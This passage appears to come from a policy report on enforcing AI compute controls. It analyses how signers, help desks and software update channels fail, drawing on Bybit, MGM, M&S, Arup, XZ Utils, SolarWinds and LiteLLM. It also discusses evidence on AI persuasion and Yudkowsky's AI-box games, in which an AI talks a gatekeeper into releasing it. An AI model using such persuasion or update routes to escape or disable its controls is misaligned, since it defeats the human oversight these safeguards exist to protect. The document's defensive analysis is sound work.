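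Requiring more signatures would not have saved Bybit. A quorum helps when its members make mistakes independently, but Bybit's signers, though they used different computers, all loaded the same page from the same supplier. Every screen showed an ordinary transfer, so a fourth or fifth signer would have approved it too. The last signer may also have been less careful than the first, since two colleagues had already approved.

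### Signing something too large to read

A payment can be described briefly and accurately by its amount, sender and recipient, so software that hadn't been tampered with could have shown Bybit's signers what they were about to do. Many AI approvals have no short, accurate description, even with an intact display.

A signer approving the release of a model with a trillion parameters sees a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, and a report on how the model performed in tests. The parameters are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and at two bytes each they fill two terabytes. Reading them at one per second would take the signer about 32,000 years and reveal almost nothing about what the model does.

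If the testers record the hash of the model file they tested, a computer can check that the signer is approving the same file. This check would expose a developer who retrained the model after the tests. But it doesn't show that the testers chose the right tests, or that the model will behave in use as it did in testing. The signer has to judge those things from the report, or trust someone else who has.

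A compute licence is short enough to display in full, but Petrie's licences don't describe the computation, so the official has to rely on the application for that. In practice, officials would mostly approve the rules for issuing licences rather than each licence.

Because rules are readable, they look easier to check than they are. For example, a rule might limit the pressure in a chemical plant's pipes "except during maintenance", with maintenance defined in a separate file. An engineer, for good reasons, proposes expanding the definition slightly to include remote software updates. The approval screen shows the one altered line, and the signer sees nothing wrong with it and approves it. The AI that runs the plant can now exceed the pressure limit whenever it updates its software. The display was accurate and complete, but the signer still approved a change she would have refused if she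 had understood its effect. In the scheme from *Governable AI*, the enforcement module would then apply the new rules as written.

Signers who face hundreds of pages will want an AI model to summarise them. This is reasonable, since a good model may catch things that a tired official would miss. But if five key holders read the same summary, they all depend on a single source, much as Bybit's signers did. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important exception. If an authoriser handled 1,000 requests a year and its summaries left out a serious problem in 1% of them (invented figures), it could issue ten bad approvals a year, each with a full set of valid signatures.

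Using several models would reduce the risk if they made different mistakes. They may make the same ones, especially if they are versions of one model or all work from the developer's account of its tests. It would also help if one key holder's staff checked the summaries against the original documents, at least for a random sample of requests. A model should not write the summary for its own release.

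An AI system that looks for suspicious requests has a similar limitation. Bybit had one for withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that transactions obtained by deception may appear normal. An AI reviewer at an authoriser would have to examine the exact file to be signed, rather than the description on the signer's screen.

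### Remedies and their cost in an emergency

The most direct remedy for a false display is a second, independent one. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends running a separate program on another secure workstation and comparing its hash, byte by byte, with the one on the signing device. The separate program matters more than the separate computer, because Sygnia found nothing wrong with Bybit's own systems, so a new laptop that opened Safe's page would probably have shown the same false transfer. For an AI authoriser, independence would mean display software from different suppliers, which is a year-round expense and takes each signer several minutes in an emergency. People in a hurry are also likely to compare only the first and last few characters of a hash.

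Readable messages would make the comparison easier. In May 2026, wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard for describing transactions in plain language, partly in response to the Bybit theft. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The description accompanies the transaction but is not part of it, so a signer now depends on the reviewers. This is still an improvement, because reviewers can check a description once, without time pressure, before thousands of people use it.

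Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for Bybit: a wallet limited to the few kinds of transfer the company needed, so that a device could display every message clearly. An AI licence could similarly have only three or four fields, such as the group of chips, the amount of work and the approved applicant. This adds almost no delay until an emergency requires something the fields can't express. The authoriser must then either refuse or use a message that its signers can't read.

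Limiting what one approval can do would reduce the damage from a mistake. A cap on transfer size would not have been enough at Bybit, because the message the signers approved changed who controlled the wallet. The limits therefore also have to cover changes to the control mechanism. The key that extends a licence by a week should not also be able to replace the safety rules or install a new public key. Smaller approvals also slow down large operations. If each approval covered 10,000 chips and took an hour, restarting 100,000 chips after an outage would take ten hours with approvals handled one after another.

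A waiting period before an approval takes effect helps only if somebody can discover the mistake and cancel the approval in time. Five days passed between the fraudulent orders from Bangladesh Bank and the release of the money, and the bank could not reach New York for much of that time. At Bybit, employees noticed a problem only after the funds had moved, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. A pending transfer could have looked just as routine on Safe's page an hour later, so the company would also have needed a separate monitor, such as the internal service Rivas and colleagues propose, which checks each transaction against fixed policies. For an AI authoriser, a day's wait would do little harm before a model release but a lot of harm before an urgent security fix.

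Confirming orders through a second channel can catch ones that nobody meant to send. After the 2016 theft, the New York Fed could clear a SWIFT request from Bangladesh's central bank only after phoning one of two or three officials whose voice samples it held. By August the two banks had agreed to withdraw the extra measures, according to sources in Fortune's *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). The sources said the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments. A senior official in Dhaka wanted more time before relying on SWIFT alone.

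Such a call would probably have stopped the Bangladesh Bank theft, because the officials would have said they had sent nothing. But if someone had called Zhou to ask whether he had approved a transfer, he would honestly have said yes. To protect a deceived signer, the caller has to read out what the signed message will do, which requires a trustworthy way to decode it.

An authoriser also has to decide what to do when it suspects that its display has been compromised. After the Bybit theft, Safe's wallet functions were unavailable for a time while customers were withdrawing over $4 billion from the exchange, according to a CoinDesk report carried by cryptonewz (2025). An authoriser that switched off its approval software would likewise be unable to sign anything. Under a dead-man's switch, chips would then stop as their licences ran out, which is safe for the public but hard on legitimate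 users. Under a design that needs a signed stop command, the authoriser might be unable to halt a dangerous system.

The authoriser could therefore make stopping easier than starting. It could require three signatures, two displays and a day's wait to release a model, but let any one key holder order an immediate halt from a separate, very simple device. This would cause more unnecessary halts, because a single mistaken or deceived key holder could shut down a hospital's computers.

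## Can staff be talked into granting access?

Sooner or later a key holder will lose her signing device. If nobody can replace it, the authoriser has lost a signer, and after a few such losses it can't issue licences at all. Somebody therefore needs the power to cancel the old device and enrol a new one. Cryptography is little help to that person in checking who is asking for a replacement, because the key holder has lost the device that would normally prove her identity.

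A stranger can call a help desk and get a new login by lying to the worker, even if everything on the worker's screen is accurate. Bybit's signers, by contrast, approved a theft because their screens were wrong.

### Why every lock has a recovery route

In large organisations, employees who forget a password, break a phone or change jobs call a help desk, sometimes from abroad or late at night. The desk is often run by a contractor, and its managers usually care how quickly callers get back to work. Help desk workers can often set a new password and register a new phone as the second proof of identity. The login system, which would have refused the caller before these changes, then treats them as the employee.

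A recovery route can also defeat a quorum. If any three of five key holders can sign, and one desk replaces lost devices for all five, someone who deceives that desk three times can sign alone. The desk is then a shared flaw of the kind that dominated the risk in the earlier quorum example. A safer rule would bar the desk from helping key holders and require three of the other four holders to approve a replacement. But if three holders lost their devices together, in an office fire for instance, nobody could restore the quorum or renew any licences.

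### MGM Resorts and Marks & Spencer

MGM Resorts, the casino company, was hacked in September 2023. In the widely repeated account, a caller posed as an employee and persuaded the help desk to restore access. That account came from people claiming to speak for the attackers, and MGM's public statements don't describe how the attackers got in. Hotel Dive (2023) called the intrusion an "alleged social engineering attack". Caesars, a rival hit a few weeks earlier, told investors that its attackers had used social engineering against an outsourced IT support vendor.

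MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) says the intruders obtained customers' personal information on 11 September, including dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Systems at MGM's hotels and casinos were down for days. The company told investors the disruption would reduce quarterly earnings from its American properties by about $100 million. S&P Global (2023) put that loss at roughly 10% of those properties' earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. One-off expenses came to less than $10 million, so nearly all the cost was lost business.

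Marks & Spencer (M&S), the British retailer, gave a fuller account of its own case. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in July 2025 that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). They posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and a third party was involved in the entry. M&S noticed late on 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and told the public on the 22nd. It already had two-factor authentication. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them.

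He did not say whose employee the attackers deceived. Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran M&S's service desk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned in May that attackers were targeting help desks able to reset passwords, according to an article carried by Kalkine. TechRadar's *Mystery of M&S hack deepens* quotes TCS as saying that none of its "systems or users were compromised". M&S later moved the service-desk contract to another provider, but told teiss that this had no bearing on its wider relationship with TCS. None of this shows whether TCS's desk took the call. Its statement could be true even if it did, because resetting a password for a convincing caller doesn't compromise the desk worker's own account.

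M&S shut down many of its own systems to contain the intrusion. It suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks and click-and-collect for nearly four, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Norman told MPs that each week without online trading cost about £10 million in profit, and that he expected M&S to lose £300 million in total before insurance. He refused to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

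That estimate looks about right in hindsight. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows adjusted profit before tax falling by £209.7 million, from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The later figure includes £100 million of insurance money, without which the drop would have been about £310 million, though other things also affected profit that year. M&S also excludes £131.3 million of incident costs from adjusted profit.

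Most of both companies' losses came from being unable to operate. M&S's general counsel advised other firms to make sure they could run on pen and paper. An authoriser can't issue a digital signature on paper, so it would need a second signing site that the compromised desk had no power over.

### Synthetic colleagues and willing payers

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London, asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud until a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to take part. Everyone else on the call was fake, and Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the fake participants in advance from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about £20 million,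 and discovered the fraud only on checking with head office. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems.

The employee looked for better evidence, as security training recommends, but accepted it through a channel the fraudsters had set up. A call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud. Faces and voices used to be good evidence because they were hard to fake, and many people still rely on them.

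In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account. The customer logs in properly and approves the payment, so every technical check passes. British customers lost £316 million this way in 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The losses were 22% higher than a year earlier and nearly equal to the £343.5 million lost to payments that customers had not approved. Banks returned £205.7 million to victims.

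Sources disagree on whether APP fraud is falling. The consultancy Frontier Economics found that it fell by £73 million in the year after refunds became mandatory in October 2024, while the banks' trade body, UK Finance, counted a 19% rise in 2025. UK Finance attributes the gap to differences in method and argues that figures based on transaction dates are incomplete. Victims can take a long time to notice a fraud, particularly an investment fraud.

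The total is also a poor guide to help-desk fraud, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which somebody pays for goods that never arrive. Two smaller categories are more like help-desk fraud, and both fell between 2021 and 2025. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* shows that cases in which a criminal posed as the police or the victim's bank fell from 29,406 to 6,016. Cases of "CEO fraud", where someone impersonates a senior manager to get an urgent payment, fell from 461 to 197. Voice cloning became cheap and convincing in those years, so the declines are evidence against the prediction that it would produce a flood of successful impersonations.

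UK Finance credits the fall in CEO fraud to public warnings and the industry's investment in prevention. Criminals may also have moved to purchase and investment scams because they are easier. But the number of cases doesn't show how large a single fraud can be. The 197 cases cost £5.6 million in total, so one fraud the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled the year's losses. An authoriser should worry about that rare large case, since a single reset could do serious damage.

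### Opinions, clicks and broken rules

The best experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. On average, participants moved about 9 points more on a 100-point agreement scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. A model tuned and prompted for maximum persuasion would move people an estimated 16 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

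Whether AI is more persuasive than people depends on the setting. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 Americans to short online debates against a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent came to agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. The human debaters were ordinary participants with no special reason to win.

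*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) removed that weakness by paying the human persuaders when they succeeded. In the study, 1,242 people took part in a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer the quiz-takers towards right or wrong ones. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. This setup is closer to fraud, because people who trusted a misleading persuader lost money. But the quiz-takers were guessing at trivia and were under no rule to ignore advice.

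Phishing experiments measure what people do, usually whether they click a link in a deceptive email. At the end of 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that 54% of people clicked the link in personalised emails written entirely by AI. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for generic phishing emails. The study divided only 101 participants among four groups, so it could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the AI and the experts. In 2025 Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. That test included no human-written emails, so it gives little evidence of how much the AI contributed.

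The strongest evidence on employees comes from a phishing study that did not test AI. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 staff of a Californian health system. Randomly assigned training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The story in the email mattered far more, with under 2% of recipients clicking in the least effective campaign and about 31% in the most effective. An annual training video therefore probably won't protect an authoriser's help desk.

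Clicking a link takes a second, and the employee may not realise that any rule applies. By contrast, a desk worker who skips an identity check knows the check exists, may have to enter a false reason for skipping it, and could lose their job. None of the AI experiments above measured this kind of deliberate rule-breaking, so they are weak evidence of how often a model could persuade a trained employee to do it.

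Older research on hospital nurses is more relevant. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. Twenty-one went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

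Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug, a doctor's name the nurses knew, and the freedom to consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Both samples were small, and because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much the chance to consult contributed. Still, one phone call, with no AI involved, got almost every nurse in the first study to break a rule. People's predictions about their own behaviour are evidently a bad basis for a security plan.

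The AI results matter here mainly because they suggest that AI could lower the cost of these attacks. If a model argues about as well as a motivated person, it can probably do about as well on a call to a help desk, and it can make thousands of those calls. The models in these experiments are several generations old, which is some reason to expect current ones to be more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues found that tuning for persuasion mattered more than a model's size.

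### Could a far more capable system persuade almost anyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to show in the 2000s that a human gatekeeper could not be relied on to keep a superintelligent AI confined. He played the AI in text conversations with people who were sure they would never release it. By his own account, he won three of five games. Both losses were among the three games he played for higher stakes. The games show that some confident people change their minds within hours, but he kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded them or whether it would have worked on someone with a real catastrophe at stake.

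Those who expect superhuman persuasion argue that a machine could do much better than Yudkowsky. It could study its target and try its arguments on simulated people first, and it would never get tired. Sceptics reply that persuasion also depends on the listener. Many people don't follow arguments closely, some hang up, and a person who knows the caller is a dangerous AI may ignore even a good argument. The experiments can't settle this because they tested systems roughly comparable to people, and the dispute is about systems far more capable than people.

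In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) accepts that a superintelligent system might manipulate people, but argues that persuasion is dangerous only if the persuaded person can hand over something important. If one employee can request a change, another must approve it, and a third step needs a physical device, then the system cannot get the change made by persuading one person. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper had sole power to release the AI, an arrangement that separation of duties is meant to prevent.

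This is a good reply to the claim that persuasion alone is enough, but Luuk's simulations support it only weakly. They model an agent searching for useful discoveries, some of which carry an extra authorisation delay. In the digital setting, the delays cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But the simulated authoriser never faces persuasion and never makes a mistake, so the simulations measure how much waiting slows a fast agent, not whether the people who control the delay could be talked into waiving it.

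The disagreement therefore comes down to whether an adversary can reach everyone whose consent it needs. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose one call in 100 persuades a desk worker to reset a login. After 100 independent calls, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(0.99)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If a second worker must also agree, and independently has the same 1% chance of giving in to each attempt, the overall chance of success falls to about 1%. If the second worker approves 90% of whatever the first one sends, the overall chance rises back to 60%. Against a persuader who wins over 90% of people, two careful and independent workers would both give in on the first attempt 81% of the time.

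So adding people works well against ordinary fraudsters but badly against the system Yudkowsky had in mind. Against that system, it is safer to remove the worker's discretion. If the software can't enrol a new device without a code from the key holder's safe, even a worker who completely believes the caller can't grant access. But somebody can change the software, and somebody must deal with a key holder who has lost the code as well. Luuk's argument holds only if the persuader can't reach those people either.

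### Which procedures help?

The cheapest defence against impersonation is a call-back, in which the help desk hangs up and rings the employee on a number already in its records. This fails if the attacker has taken over that number or persuaded another department to change it, so changes to contact details need the same protection as resets. A call-back also does little for a victim of APP fraud, who will confirm that she made the payment, and it would have done equally little for Bybit's signers.

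Waiting periods have a similar limit. British banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which helps a customer who has been rushed. It would help less in a romance scam, where victims make an average of 9.7 payments per case, according to UK Finance, and keep paying despite having time to reconsider between payments. For a help desk, the wait is more useful if the real employee gets a warning on every device and address on file, since she will know at once that she didn't make the request. An authoriser should count the wait in working days, because attackers may strike just before a holiday, as they did when they entered M&S on the Thursday before Easter.

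A waiting period is hardest to enforce in an emergency. A caller who says that a hospital's chips will stop in an hour gives the desk a decent reason to break the rule, and may be telling the truth. The authoriser can make such calls rarer by renewing licences early. If a seven-day licence comes up for renewal on day three, a key holder who loses her device has four days to replace it. The desk could also be allowed to extend an existing licence by one day in an emergency, but not to issue credentials. An attacker who deceived a worker would then gain one day of computing on chips that already had permission to run, and would have to repeat the deception the next day.

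Two-person rules need a second person who hasn't heard the caller's story. She should get the request without her colleague's recommendation, look up the employee herself, and be free to refuse without explaining the delay to an angry executive. This roughly doubles the labour for each reset, which is practical for a few dozen key holders and operators but much less so for the 50,000 people who use M&S's systems.

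In-person checks are the strongest against an adversary that exists only as software or a voice on the phone. While it rebuilt, M&S banned remote work on its systems, so staff had to be inside a protected data centre. Norman said this slowed recovery. Meeting face to face also lets a third party notice that something is wrong. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded can call the police. In one case, two customers came in to withdraw £15,000 for roofers who were waiting outside in a van. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, though nobody can know exactly what the customers would have paid.

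An in-person check won't stop an accomplice with good forged papers, or a genuine key holder who has been bribed or deceived. It also takes a day or more if the key holder is abroad. With five key holders who may each lose a device once in several years, this delay is a minor drawback, and the authoriser could appoint a spare holder to act in the meantime.

Luuk warns that commercial pressure tends to weaken or remove approval steps that cause delay. The New York Fed's short-lived phone checks on Bangladesh Bank's payments were an example. To test whether staff still follow the rules, an authoriser could pay outsiders to call its desk every month, under supervision, and record how often they got a reset. But even 100 failed attempts in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and the result would cover only callers no more persuasive than the ones hired.

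## What can go wrong through a validly signed update?

An adversary who cannot deceive a key holder or a help desk may still be able to change the software that enforces the control. The enforcement module in *Governable AI*, the firmware on today's AI chips and the programs that display requests to signers all contain code that somebody will eventually need to correct. Corrections reach a machine in six stages:

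1. Programmers change the source code, the human-readable text of the program.
2. Other programmers review the change.
3. A build server turns the source code into a file that machines can run.
4. The publisher signs the file.
5. A distribution service delivers it.
6. Each machine checks the signature and installs the file.

The signature protects the file only from the fourth stage onwards, so the check fails if somebody alters the file on its way to the machine. If somebody altered it earlier, or the programmers made a mistake, the publisher signs the bad file and the check succeeds.

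### Source code and review: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained it alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 published a release containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that installed it. The whole effort took two years, according to TechTarget. Jia Tan was authorized to publish the release and signed it with a genuine key.

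Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so a reviewer of that code would have missed it. The release had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and Invicti's *The xz-utils backdoor* estimated that only a small percentage of the world's systems could be directly vulnerable. The backdoor would probably have reached ordinary servers within a few more months.

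Review works if the reviewer is independent of the author and knows the code well enough to object. A small project may have no such reviewer. The code that checks AI licences would also be small and specialised, and after a few years only one or two people might understand it.

### Build: SolarWinds and TanStack

SolarWinds sells network-management software called Orion. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service put malware on the company's build server. The malware replaced a source file with an altered version while the server was building Orion, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered software with its own certificate and, from late March 2020, sent it to customers as a routine update.

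The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the tampered software. According to the White House, the hackers went further into the networks of only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody traced the problem to Orion for more than eight months. The security firm FireEye traced it to the update in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. FireEye had begun that investigation after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

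Since then, many publishers have added provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records, describes an attack on 11 May 2026 that they failed to stop. Attackers ran their code inside the real build process of TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools. The malicious packages came with valid, accurate provenance naming TanStack's project and build process. SLSA says a build system that met its stricter standard, which requires each build to be isolated from the others, would have blocked this route.

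InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack admitted that detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. By then the malware was spreading by itself, and it reached more than 170 packages, including official libraries from the French AI company Mistral. According to Mistral (2026), its compromised packages were online for roughly three hours, and some of them didn't work.

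### Signing and publication: OpenAI and LiteLLM

The TanStack malware also infected the computers of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware reached source code repositories containing the company's app-signing certificates. Six weeks earlier, a different compromised library had run in OpenAI's signing process for Mac apps, which also had access to a certificate, as the company disclosed at the time.

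In May, OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates but replaced them as a precaution. It waited 30 days before fully revoking the old Mac certificate, because immediate revocation could have stopped people from installing its genuine apps. In the meantime it relied on a second check. Apple separately approves each Mac app, and OpenAI had blocked that approval for anything new signed with the old certificate. A chip that accepts any firmware with the manufacturer's signature has no second check.

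The best-documented attack of 2026 on AI software was on LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models. LiteLLM was compromised twice in seven months. In March, attackers obtained a token that let them publish new versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the malicious versions 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. According to Trend Micro, engineers noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines.

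LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and "stronger security gates". In May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used that key in October to take control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Dholakia, Jaffer and Jensen (2026) confirmed for the company that the new release process published a malicious version on 21 October. It was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

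The second attack was possible partly because LiteLLM's approval step let the same credentials submit a release and approve it. The hackers used one stolen set to do both for the malicious release, according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

### Delivery and installation: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash takes down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a new file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. According to its analysis, the file called for 21 pieces of information, but the installed program supplied only 20. Earlier files had never used the 21st, so the mismatch hadn't shown up in testing. Computers that loaded the new file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

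Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but crashed computers often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of them back online.

Customers could choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program for safety. They couldn't delay the smaller files, which the company sent to everyone at once because it considered them routine.

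| Case | What failed | Reach | Time to discovery | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted maintainer was hostile | Mostly test editions of Linux | About five weeks | Slow logins |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build server was compromised | Fewer than 18,000 customers | More than eight months | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers had a publishing token | Over 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes to first report | Crashing machines |
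| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Testing missed an honest error | 8.5 million machines | Almost immediate | Crashing machines |

Most of these attacks were discovered because the attackers were clumsy. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, the March LiteLLM malware crashed computers, and the TanStack malware broke tests. SolarWinds' attackers were more careful and went undetected until they stole from a security company. There may well be quieter compromises that nobody has found. Such compromises are a particular worry for AI controls, because a chip with a disabled licence check would keep running normally, as its honest users expect.

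### Can a control be repaired without making it easy to disable?

An AI control that accepts updates can be repaired, but whoever controls the updates can also disable it. A control fixed in silicon can't be tampered with remotely, but its mistakes can't be corrected either. Petrie has proposed one design of each kind.

The earlier proposal, in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts the licence check in firmware and measures use in clock cycles. A manufacturer could add this to chips it had already sold. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. A later update could add finer controls or replace the signature algorithm used for licences. The ability to replace the algorithm looks more valuable now than it did in 2024, given this year's doubts about P-256.

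The chip checks licences against the regulator's public key, but that key is stored in the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature on the firmware prevents somebody from replacing it. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of a group of regulators might have to sign each licence, but one signature from the manufacturer on a new version of the firmware could make all their signatures irrelevant. Petrie lists a stolen firmware key and a corrupt employee among the risks. He also thinks manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, but in this design they can still remove the licensing system altogether.

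In the hardwired design, no firmware update can replace the regulator's public key or remove the check. But updates can still change the ordinary software on the chip that carries requests out and licences back. Petrie treats that software as untrusted. A bad update could stop the chips by preventing licences from arriving, but it couldn't make a security block accept a false licence. So the hardwired design is still vulnerable to an accident like CrowdStrike's, though much less so to a hidden change like the one at SolarWinds.

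But chip designs also start as source code that people review and software converts into a layout. An error or backdoor introduced during that process would be permanent in every chip made from the design. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. His mix of block designs would limit the harm from a mistake in any one design. But if the designers left part of the chip outside the control, the only repair would be a new chip.

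The choice between firmware and hardwired controls depends on whether a serious design error or a captured update channel is more likely. The first version of any control will probably contain errors, which favours starting with firmware. Petrie also proposes starting with firmware and moving to hardware when it is ready. The hardwired version becomes more attractive once outsiders have spent a few years attacking the firmware version and finding its mistakes.

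A designer could also combine a small fixed core with updatable software around it. The core might contain two signature algorithms and a one-way switch for retiring the first if it became weak. That would allow one foreseeable repair without allowing arbitrary changes. Someone would still have to decide when to use the switch, and any unforeseen repair would still need new hardware.

### The pressure to patch quickly

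Most safeguards for updates involve a delay, which became harder to justify in autumn 2026. In October the authorities warned of serious flaws, some found with AI's help, in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. In mid-November they urged organisations to quickly install a fix for Java, another widely used language.

The same month brought a run of outages at large organisations. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations given so far:

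- On 17 November the NSA lost an internal network used for classified messages. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up".
- Microsoft blamed its outage of 11 November partly on a failed server upgrade. It found a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.
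- Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase a software bug.

The US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. Only the NSA's outage has an official link to urgent security patching, so one of the month's failures is confirmed to have resulted from haste, and the other two were ordinary update failures. Clayton expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). Former security officials gave a similar warning to DiMolfetta (2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

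Delaying an update is also risky. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to study security patches and find the flaws those patches fix, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Once a fix is public, everyone who hasn't installed it is more exposed. An authoriser that discovered a flaw in its licence check would have to choose between sending an untested fix to every chip and leaving the flaw unpatched while it tested the fix.

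### Which safeguards would help?

**Reproducible builds** address the problem at SolarWinds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Independent groups can then build the program themselves and compare hashes. A clean rebuild of Orion would not have matched the file that SolarWinds signed, and SLSA makes the same point about TanStack. With XZ, a group that built from the public source code would have found a discrepancy, but one that built from the packaged release would have reproduced the backdoor.

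Chip makers usually keep their firmware's source code secret, so a regulator would need to arrange access for a few trusted laboratories. The chip could then require signatures from both the manufacturer and a laboratory before accepting an update. This would end the manufacturer's sole control over updates, and seems to me the most useful single change to Petrie's firmware design. The second signature would not have caught CrowdStrike's error, because an exact copy of a faulty file contains the same fault.

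**Public logs of released software** record the hash of each update, much as the logs introduced after DigiNotar record certificates. Apple uses this approach for the servers behind some of its AI features, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. For AI chips, a log would make it hard to secretly give one favoured owner a version without the licence check, because the extra version would appear in the log and somebody could ask what it was for.

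A log doesn't show whether the software it lists is safe. The TanStack attackers signed malicious packages through Sigstore, which records signatures in a public log. The log is most useful when someone checks each entry against a list of approved releases and raises an alarm within minutes if there is no match. According to SLSA, both TanStack build runs that released malicious packages were recorded as failed, so even a simple alert for packages released by failed runs would have detected the attack.

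**Staged rollout**, which sends an update to a few machines first, is the obvious remedy for a CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike adopted it for its smaller files afterwards. Suppose a fault crashes one machine in 1,000 (an invented rate), and the first stage covers 3,000 machines. If crashes are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(0.999)^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

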